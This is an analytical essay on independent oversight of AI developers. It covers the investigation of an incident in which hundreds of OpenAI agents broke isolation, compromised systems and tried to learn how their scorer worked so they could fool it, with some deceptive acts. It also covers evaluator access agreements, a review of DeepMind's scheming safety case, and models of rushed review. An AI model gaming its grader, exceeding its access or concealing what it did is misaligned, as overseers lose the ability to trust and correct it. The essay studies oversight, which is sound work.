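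The evaluators had fuller evidence on their third visit than on the first two. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts (each a record of what one agent did and thought), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack worked but not how many agents stayed out of it. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, that covered nearly every agent that had used the agents' main message board. To check the coverage, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their writers, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They also learned on the third visit that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity.

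Six days was still far too short for the investigators to read the material, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive.

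GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have caught one. They thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. They reached an answer, but the deadline made it less reliable in ways they could describe but not fully correct.

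OpenAI also limited the questions the investigators could examine. The agreement listed seven, including which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to conceal it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI set the period under investigation to end on 13 July, although by its own account the agents' compromise of its systems continued after that date.

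The permitted questions were more useful for reconstructing the incident than for deciding whether to resume training. A committee making that decision would mostly want to know whether the behaviour would recur and whether the new safeguards would stop it, but the investigators were not allowed to examine either question. They also could not run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

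Despite all this, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had initially reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The correction matters because an agent that wants to deceive its examiner poses a different problem from one that wants to copy the answers.

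Commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted that the investigation described in the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was independent. They objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that OpenAI could redact the text and refuse to invite anyone next time. One pointed out that using a model from the incident to read the evidence would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice.

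Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about dependence. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the reported facts, many of which rest on data the investigators checked, and be more cautious about the tone and emphasis.

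### Control over publication

An evaluator's freedom to publish has varied a lot, even for the same evaluator at the same company. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

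The public learned less from the summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to Reuters, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future. A company has good reason to keep unpatched flaws in its monitoring secret, but it is harder to see how it gains security by stopping an evaluator from saying that something important is missing.

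Despite these restrictions, at least one evaluator has publicly criticised a company whose goodwill it needed. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The criticism appeared on 8 May, about three months after the report, so it was more useful for the next risk report than for any decision based on this one.

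### The autumn agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, and give them employee-level access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, but that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

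Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The table compares these agreements, using Reuters and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) for Anthropic, and thezvi, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* for OpenAI. A dash means these accounts give no detail on that point.

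| Agreement | Duration and staff | Scope | Employees and internal messages | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Duration: —. Six people | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Internal messages: — | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can dispute them publicly |
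| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months. Six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Pre-approved staff. Apollo must inform OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else. No Slack | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material. Staff remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Employees: —. No Slack | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
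| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. Staff: — | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved researchers. No Slack | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining the model's internal workings | Employees: —. No Slack | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some |

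Critics argued that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi added that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission because California is suing the company partly for allegedly breaking its own policies.

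OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for checking OpenAI's safety claims.

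The reply is fair about what a good embedded evaluation looks like, since nobody has run enough of them to know, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise. Altman set the standard when he compared the access to an employee's, and an ordinary employee can message a colleague without first telling the company. OpenAI also had an example to work from, because Anthropic had announced terms a month earlier that came closer to that description.

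The four agreements differ in scope, time and publication rights. METR can examine only one training run, but it decides what to search for and which experiments to run. That is more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face investigation, where the questions were fixed in advance. Apollo has four months, which is long enough to follow up an odd result. Transluce's right to publish is weakest for models that OpenAI does not intend to release. Publication may matter most for these models, because one of them mainly drove the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in a similar model, OpenAI would learn of it but the public would not.

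### Anthropic's exclusions and small team

Anthropic's terms look better on almost every line of the table, but the public knows them mostly from the company's announcement. METR did not immediately comment to Reuters. It is unclear how long the six people will have for each question, because no duration has been stated.

Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that this comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with what employees produce while also trying to design their own tests.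 Krell sells a competing kind of expertise, but he still prefers the arrangement to having none. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people similarly received far more material than they could read.

Among the exclusions, customer data and legal advice are ordinary things to withhold, and METR can probably do most of its work without them. Model architecture, the basic design of the system, is more important. Much current monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, and a new design could let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down. An evaluator who is not allowed to learn about the design would have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour, perhaps after the company had committed to the new design. Reuters quotes an unnamed person familiar with past dealings as saying that disputes and redactions follow when valuable trade secrets are also evidence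 about risk.

Anthropic considers architecture especially likely to leak, and a leak could help a less careful competitor. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, doubts that AI companies are a special case. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she notes that reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. A company could reduce the risk by showing the architecture to one or two METR staff under stricter terms. They could then at least warn that monitoring was about to become harder.

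Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

### What employees will tell an assessor

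Von Arx said that interviews matter because employees can point out questions that an assessor would not have thought to look up in documents. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained, among other things, how the company had assembled the data.

OpenAI later fired Tomek Korbak, one of its contacts for that investigation, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the other two signatories of the October letter. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the company's investigators identified the researcher as Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face report. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them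 had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

OpenAI stands by its explanation that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. It said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had authorisation to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. Wang said the stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She attributes this to a permission she had asked OpenAI to remove nearly a year earlier.

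An outsider cannot decide between these accounts, because the evidence is in private messages and an unpublished internal investigation. OpenAI may well have had a legitimate reason for the dismissal, since any company may dismiss staff who leak its designs. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe they can safely do. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. An employee who saw that disagreement and then the dismissal could conclude that helping an assessor is risky, even if the two events were unrelated.

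Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that the fear among former colleagues, which the three also describe in their letter, extends to talking to third parties. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an interest in the matter. Still, Apollo's terms would make such fear more harmful. If an employee who is not on the approved list brings the assessors a worry, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision probably wouldn't accept that, though one confident of the company's goodwill would, and Apollo would never know it had missed the conversation. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI if its account of the dismissals is correct.

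### A review with plenty of time and little access

A team that reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case had the opposite problem from the Hugging Face investigators. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public documents.

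The safety case addresses the danger that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests on simplified tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both claims are correct, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

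Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the logic of every step, with two members taking one branch each and criticising each other's work. Others worked out how a model used inside Google might cause severe harm, and looked for ways that would not require much stealth. Toward the end, the team developed the three most promising arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. A short deadline badly weakens this kind of work, because reviewers have to set aside the developer's argument and build a rival one.

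Some of the gaps the reviewers found in DeepMind's paper were simple. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The paper applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory, and what future observation would invalidate it.

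The reviewers' most important objection was to the first step of DeepMind's argument, the assumption that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. DeepMind offered little evidence for this. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one change without being stealthy, and the usual controls did not stop it.

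The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that a model intending to cause harm would face people looking for suspicious changes. That reply would need evidence about how closely Google's staff check an AI system's work, the kind of information the reviewers lacked.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended that developers supply a description of the system and where it will run, their own hazard analysis, and a statement of which decision the safety case is meant to support. Without these, the reviewers often could not tell whether DeepMind had not done an analysis or had just not published it. A few hours with the people who wrote the case might have settled several of these points. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument,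 which let them criticise it without asking permission. But they could not establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5, or whether DeepMind had written it purely as research.

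## Theory: how a body can keep its powers and lose its influence

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had three months but few documents. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more than a thousand transcripts but only six days, and neither team had the power to stop anything. Economists and sociologists have studied what happens when a body has the written power to stop a project but runs short of time or knowledge. Most of their models describe ordinary companies, with bosses, subordinates and boards. These models can show how a review body might lose its influence, but not how often this happens at AI companies.

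### How long faults take to find

Suppose a system has one serious fault, and the testers have the same small chance of finding it on each day of the review. If the search takes m days on average, the chance that they find the fault within T days is

1 − exp(−T/m)

where exp(−T/m) is the chance that the fault is still hidden after T days. For a fault that takes 60 days to find on average, a review of 180 days succeeds 95 percent of the time and a review of 7 days succeeds 11 percent of the time. For a fault that takes 2 days on average, the one-week review still succeeds 97 percent of the time.

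A cut in time therefore does most damage to the search for slow faults, and the damage can be hard to notice. If a system has ten quick faults and ten slow ones, a one-week review finds about eleven of the twenty. An executive who receives a list of eleven real problems may well think the review was thorough, although it missed nearly all the slow faults. The 60-day figure is only an illustration, but it is plausible, since one tester of GPT-4 said that a concerning capability came to light only after two months.

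Automated testing, which developers often say makes up for the lost time, helps only with faults that the tests can detect. To find as much in 7 days as in 180, the search would have to run about 26 times faster, which is realistic for some work, such as trying thousands of known attacks overnight. At ten times the speed, the chance of finding the slow fault is 69 percent. If the tests can detect half of the slow faults, even the full speed-up raises the average chance of finding one to only 53 percent. AI agents that read transcripts may widen the range of detectable faults, but people need time to catch the agents' mistakes, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

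The assumption of a constant daily chance is unrealistic for two reasons. Testers need time to learn a new system. If that takes three days, a one-week review has only four days left, and its chance of finding the slow fault drops from 11 to 6 percent. Testers also eventually run out of ideas. The last month of a long review may then find little, and cutting it would reduce the chance of finding a fault by less than the formula implies.

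### Formal and real authority

A review body that has run out of time still has to give an answer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this problem with a boss, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. Each can work at learning which projects are good, and the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because she would probably do worse choosing for herself. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

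The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the boss is a review body and the subordinate is a developer who knows its own system well, so that e is 0.9. If the review body learns enough to judge in 80 percent of cases, E is 0.8 and the developer makes the real decision in 18 percent. If a shorter review window cuts E to 0.3, the developer's share rises to 63 percent, even though the charter hasn't changed and the review body still signs every approval.

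How much the cut matters depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the share of her best possible result that the boss can expect when the subordinate gets his way. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect E + (1 − E)eα of that best result. In the example, the cut lowers her expected share from 0.96 to 0.87 if α is 0.9, and from 0.89 to 0.62 if α is 0.5. Much of the disagreement about light review at AI companies is about α. People who trust developers to care about safety nearly as much as reviewers do will expect a small loss, while people who think commercial pressure dominates will expect a large one.

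The example holds e fixed, but in the full model the subordinate works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him. Cutting the boss's time could therefore improve or worsen her results, because she loses control but gets better-prepared proposals. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its bosses have slightly too much to supervise, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

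This is a weak argument for overloading safety reviewers, because the subordinate's extra effort goes into finding projects he likes, which may not be the safest ones. Aghion and Tirole also contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking always improves behaviour. A safety review involves both kinds of problem, since nobody knows beforehand which safeguards will work best, but hiding a bad test result is clearly misconduct.

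Adding members to a committee may not help much either. In the model, when several bosses share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to do the reading and hopes another will. Under a common assumption about how burdensome effort is, the group learns less than a single boss would.

Aghion and Tirole also model urgency by having the boss start investigating only when a proposal arrives and choose when to stop and approve it regardless. Waiting costs money because a better product will eventually replace this one, and later days of checking are less productive than earlier ones. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she never checks at all. An AI company that expects to replace a model within months therefore has a reason to shorten the review, even if nobody there wants a weaker review.

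A subordinate who expects the boss to dislike his project may submit it late, so that she has less time to discover what is wrong with it. Aghion and Tirole only sketch this possibility, but they point out that the boss could then treat lateness as a warning and look harder. That would be a sensible rule, but few committees that receive a file on Thursday for a Monday launch are likely to follow it. Reviewers can also avoid the problem by starting before the proposal arrives, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

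### What happens at the deadline

The boss in this model approves projects she doesn't understand because she is assumed to prefer the subordinate's favourite project to none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole show what changes if one possible project would leave her worse off than doing nothing. If the subordinate has evidence she can check, she can refuse approval until he rules that project out, and so obtain information she had no time to gather herself. This doesn't work if he can offer only his word.

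For a review body, a lot therefore depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if it has not reached a judgement by the deadline. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which ten have a serious fault and the rest are harmless. Reviewers need 60 days on average to reach a judgement on either kind, and their judgements are always correct.

| If reviewers have not answered | Review window | Faulty systems released | Harmless systems held past the deadline |
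|---|---|---|---|
| The project proceeds | 180 days | 0.5 | 0 |
| The project proceeds | 7 days | 8.9 | 0 |
| The project waits | 180 days | 0 | 4.5 |
| The project waits | 7 days | 0 | 80 |

The same cut in review time leads to false approvals under the first rule and delay under the second. False approvals harm users and the public, perhaps much later. Delay harms the developer, who notices it immediately and so has a good reason to give the reviewers more time, staff or evidence.

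The table makes waiting look safer than it would be in practice. With 80 harmless systems in the queue, executives would press the reviewers to accept weaker evidence. They might also reverse the burden of proof, as NASA managers did before losing a space shuttle, and ask reviewers to prove that a system is dangerous. The company would be following the "proceed" rule even though its written rule was still "wait".

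Proceeding without a review can be a better rule than waiting for one. If one system in ten is faulty, releasing an unreviewed system does more good than harm on average, unless the harm from a faulty release is more than nine times the benefit of a harmless one. Proceeding is probably fine for a chatbot that might give clumsy answers, but it is very hard to defend for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

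Another possibility, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, is to let the project start and review it afterwards. The boss can still stop the project, but stopping is more disruptive by then, so she does it only when the harm is large. This works for faults that show up early and do reversible damage. OpenAI can quickly halt a model's outputs while the model runs on the company's own systems, which helps keep damage reversible, but it can't recall a stolen model.

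### Why managers may tell a stricter board less

Reviewers get much of their information from the people they review, who can choose what to tell them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) modeled this choice with a chief executive and a board of directors. The board advises the executive and also monitors him, which in the model means sometimes taking a decision away from him. It does both jobs better if he shares what he knows, so he has to weigh better advice against the risk of losing control.

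Let U be the uncertainty he faces without good advice and V the smaller uncertainty he faces with it. Let b be the value he places on staying in control, and let I be the board's independence, from 0 to 1. He shares his information if

U − V ≥ I × V × (b − V)

The left side is his gain from better advice, and the right side is his expected loss from closer monitoring, after allowing for the better choices an informed board makes when it takes over. If he values control enough for the right side to be positive, the right side grows with the board's independence, because independent directors find it easier to act against him. Above a certain level of independence, he tells the board nothing. The owners may then do better with a friendlier board that knows what is going on.

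Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result for subordinates. In their model, the boss's preferred project would give the subordinate some share of his own best result, and an informed subordinate helps the boss to learn only if that share is greater than e. In the earlier example, where the developer's e is 0.9, the developer would help the reviewers only if it expected their decision to give it more than 90 percent of what it wanted, and few developers facing a possible refusal would expect that.

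These models suggest that making review bodies more independent, as critics of AI companies often ask, could backfire if nothing else changes. Adams and Ferreira conclude that independence is not enough without better access to information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an obvious concern because company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations.

But the result depends on assumptions that a safety policy can change. Adams and Ferreira assume that the board cannot punish the executive for withholding information, because directors with little time don't know what to ask for. A policy can list the test results that a developer must hand over, which makes a missing file easy to spot. The board in the model also has some chance of learning the same facts without the executive. The higher that chance, the less his silence matters. Employees who can speak freely and outside evaluators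 with their own access raise it, which makes the board's independence more useful.

Adams and Ferreira also consider having one board advise and another monitor, as companies in Germany and some other countries do. The executive tells the advisers everything, provided they don't pass it on, because they can't overrule him. The monitoring board should then be as independent as possible, but if the executive values control highly, that board learns only what it can get from other sources. An AI company could similarly separate the safety engineers who help to fix a model from the committee that later judges it. Developers would probably be franker with the engineers. Without its own testers, though, the committee would be independent but know too little to judge the model.

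There is little direct evidence on any of this. Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain the more general problem that a board's membership and behaviour are intertwined. For example, if companies in trouble appoint more independent directors, a simple comparison of companies would make independence look harmful.

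### Structures kept for legitimacy

In these economic models, a review body would influence decisions if it knew enough. Sociologists offer a less charitable explanation, that the body may never have influenced them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often create departments and procedures because the law, public opinion and professional custom treat them as signs of a responsible organisation. Having them brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Their examples include safety departments, which accountants assign a value to without being able to measure what they contribute.

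Official procedure eventually gets in the way of the work. An organisation then becomes less efficient if it follows the procedure strictly, but loses trust if it openly drops it. According to Meyer and Rowan, the stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps its formal structure while staff do the daily work in whatever way is practical. Managers keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and make inspection a formality. People assume their colleagues act in good faith and overlook signs that they don't. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies often go along with this.

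Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but can't as easily tell whether a school has educated someone. The safety of an AI model is closer to the school example. But AI companies also have public failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which make a purely ceremonial review harder to maintain.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a review body has lost influence because its members know too little, giving them time and information should restore it. If the company keeps the body for appearances, a longer review window won't change what the company releases. Both explanations can be true of one company, and a body that began as a real check can become ceremonial after a few years of deadlines it can't meet.

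A safety review can be useless even when the company follows its procedure exactly. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. If a company's policy promises a full review and the committee only skims a summary, the gap is between policy and practice. The gap is between means and ends if the committee reads everything but the tests don't measure the danger. Bromley and Powell consider this second gap more common and more consequential. More time does little to close it, because 180 days with the wrong test may find no more than seven days would. Audits of procedural compliance, like Anthropic's, will usually miss it.

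Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, can happen without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies, found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies left the response to local units without coordinating it, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A hurried AI company could also end up with a safety review body in name only without anyone having planned it.

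The closest evidence from AI companies concerns ethics staff. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. Ethics workers described the product teams as agreeable, and many people said they were happy to help. But the ethics workers lacked authority and resources, and concerns that might delay a launch or take too much time risked going unaddressed. They also lost the relationships and institutional knowledge they depended on because of frequent reorganisations.

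The interviews by Ali and colleagues support Meyer and Rowan's account. They are good evidence that decoupling happens at technology companies, but they can't show how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those who spoke may not be typical. Their work also covered matters such as fairness and privacy, and a team that tests for catastrophic risks may have more authority.

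The sociological account also has a more hopeful side. Meyer and Rowan argue that ceremonial commitments aren't simply empty, because people who publicly support a procedure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues that the problem in what critics call ethics washing is the failure to turn principles into regular practice, not the principles themselves. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how staff can close the gap between principles and practice by acting on a commitment that began as a symbol. An engineer can argue much more easily for a report that the company's own policy requires than for one requested as a favour.

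### What a weak review can still do

Even a review that catches few faults may discourage people from submitting bad projects. Suppose a team knows its system has a fault and would gain one unit if the system were approved. If the reviewers have an 11 percent chance of finding the fault, as in the one-week review, hiding it stops being worthwhile once the penalty for being caught exceeds about eight units. A short review can therefore deter as well as a long one if its penalties are heavier. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting refusals must allow for this self-censorship.

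However, deterrence only works on faults that the developer knows about, and many slow faults are slow because nobody has noticed them. A weak review therefore protects better against dishonest developers than against honest mistakes. If the company punishes concealment but not ignorance, a team may even skip a test whose result it would have to disclose.

A weak review also leaves a record, but how useful that record is depends on its detail. Aghion and Tirole mention a legal view that directors and parent companies should bear more liability for harm when they oversee fewer activities, because they have more real authority over each. On that reasoning, a court would want to know how long the reviewers had and which documents they received, as well as how they voted.

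The same record can also protect the company. Meyer and Rowan observe that using accepted procedures helps an organisation look responsible and avoid claims of negligence. A one-line approval after two days of reading would serve that purpose well, but a later investigator would learn very little from it unless the reviewers had also written down what they didn't have time to check.

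## Experiments on reviewers and groups under time pressure

The economic models assume that reviewers with less time learn less. Researchers can test this by giving comparable people different amounts of time for similar cases and counting their mistakes. The participants in the main experiments were radiologists, auditors, journal referees and students, so we also need to consider how well each result carries over to a board of experts.

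### Radiologists at double speed

A radiologist, like a safety reviewer, searches a large file for a fault that may not be there. Sokolovskaya and seven colleagues (2015) describe a pilot study in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*. They selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, sorted them into four levels of difficulty, and measured how long each of five qualified radiologists normally took to report on a scan. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

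At normal speed, the five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports, or 10 percent. At double speed they made 16 in 60, or 27 percent, and four of the five did worse. This roughly matches the detection formula, which predicts that halving the time would raise a miss rate of 10 percent to about 32 percent if every scan contained one serious finding.

With only 120 reports, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Sokolovskaya wants a larger study at several hospitals to confirm the result. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a broader objection from Muroff and Berlin that many studies of reading speed generalise to the whole profession from few radiologists and few scans. In other research, nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, though they said they could not have kept it up.

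Some evidence suggests that speed matters less in everyday work. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, in which speed appeared to cause fewer errors than other human and technical factors did. This may be compatible with the result from Sokolovskaya's team, because radiologists who set their own pace can slow down for difficult scans. Those scans also produce more errors, so comparing fast and slow readings will understate the effect of haste. Sokolovskaya's team imposed the faster pace regardless of how difficult the scan was. A review body with a fixed launch date similarly has little freedom to slow down for a difficult case.

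Radiologists have seen thousands of scans and know what a tumour looks like, but reviewers of a new AI model may be looking for behaviour that nobody has described yet. Rushing probably does more damage when the search is unfamiliar. However, the radiologists worked alone, while members of a committee can catch one another's mistakes.

### Auditors and the price of efficiency

Auditors check a company's account of itself against the evidence, usually with a deadline. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, gave auditors different amounts of time for audit tasks. As the time pressure increased, they worked faster but less well.

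The radiology figures show how working faster can increase both sound reports and major misses. At normal speed, a radiologist reads 12 scans and produces about 11 reports without a major miss and one with. At double speed, she reads 24 scans in the same time and produces about 18 sound reports and 6 with a major miss. A manager who counts finished reports, or even sound ones, will think the faster pace is an improvement. For a safety review body, the six bad reports matter much more than the seven extra good ones, because one false approval can do more harm than several prompt approvals do good.

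*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, similarly distinguishes doing a task well from doing it quickly. It concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity for thought.

However, work by Choo (1995) and Glover (1997) suggests that auditors' judgement improves as pressure rises from low to moderate. Perry (2015) also concludes, in a doctoral dissertation, that time pressure improves audit judgement while workload pressure does not, although some of the results were not consistently statistically significant. A little pressure might help partly because audit files contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which a slightly hurried auditor may ignore to concentrate on the evidence that matters.

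Task complexity may determine which effect is stronger. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, a field experiment with 63 public accountants, found that pressure and complexity interacted to reduce effectiveness. Reviewing a frontier model is complex, and reviewers often can't tell in advance which details are irrelevant. More frequent releases also add to reviewers' workload, and Perry found no benefit from that kind of pressure.

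### Waiting time and working time

The main evidence that a shorter deadline can be harmless comes from academic publishing. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 referees, who advise the editors of the *Journal of Public Economics* on whether to publish a paper. They randomly gave some referees six weeks to report and others four. Some of those with four weeks were also offered $100 for meeting the deadline, and the journal told another group that it would publish their turnaround times.

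The shorter deadline alone cut the median time for a report from 48 days to 36, with little or no effect on the quality of the reports or on referees' willingness to review. Paying referees made them faster still. This was a large randomised experiment on experts doing their real work, and in those respects it is better evidence than any of the laboratory studies.

The likely explanation is that a referee may need only a day or two to read a paper and write the report, and the paper just waits for most of the six weeks. A shorter deadline makes the referee start sooner without reducing the hours spent on the review. Sokolovskaya's radiologists had no waiting time to cut, because her team measured only the time they spent working and then halved it.

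Suppose a review body needs ten working days for testing, reading and discussion, and the company allows fifteen. Cutting the review window to ten days removes only waiting time and probably does no harm. It may even help, because members will discuss the file while they still remember it. Cutting another five days could look the same when announced, but it would remove half the working time.

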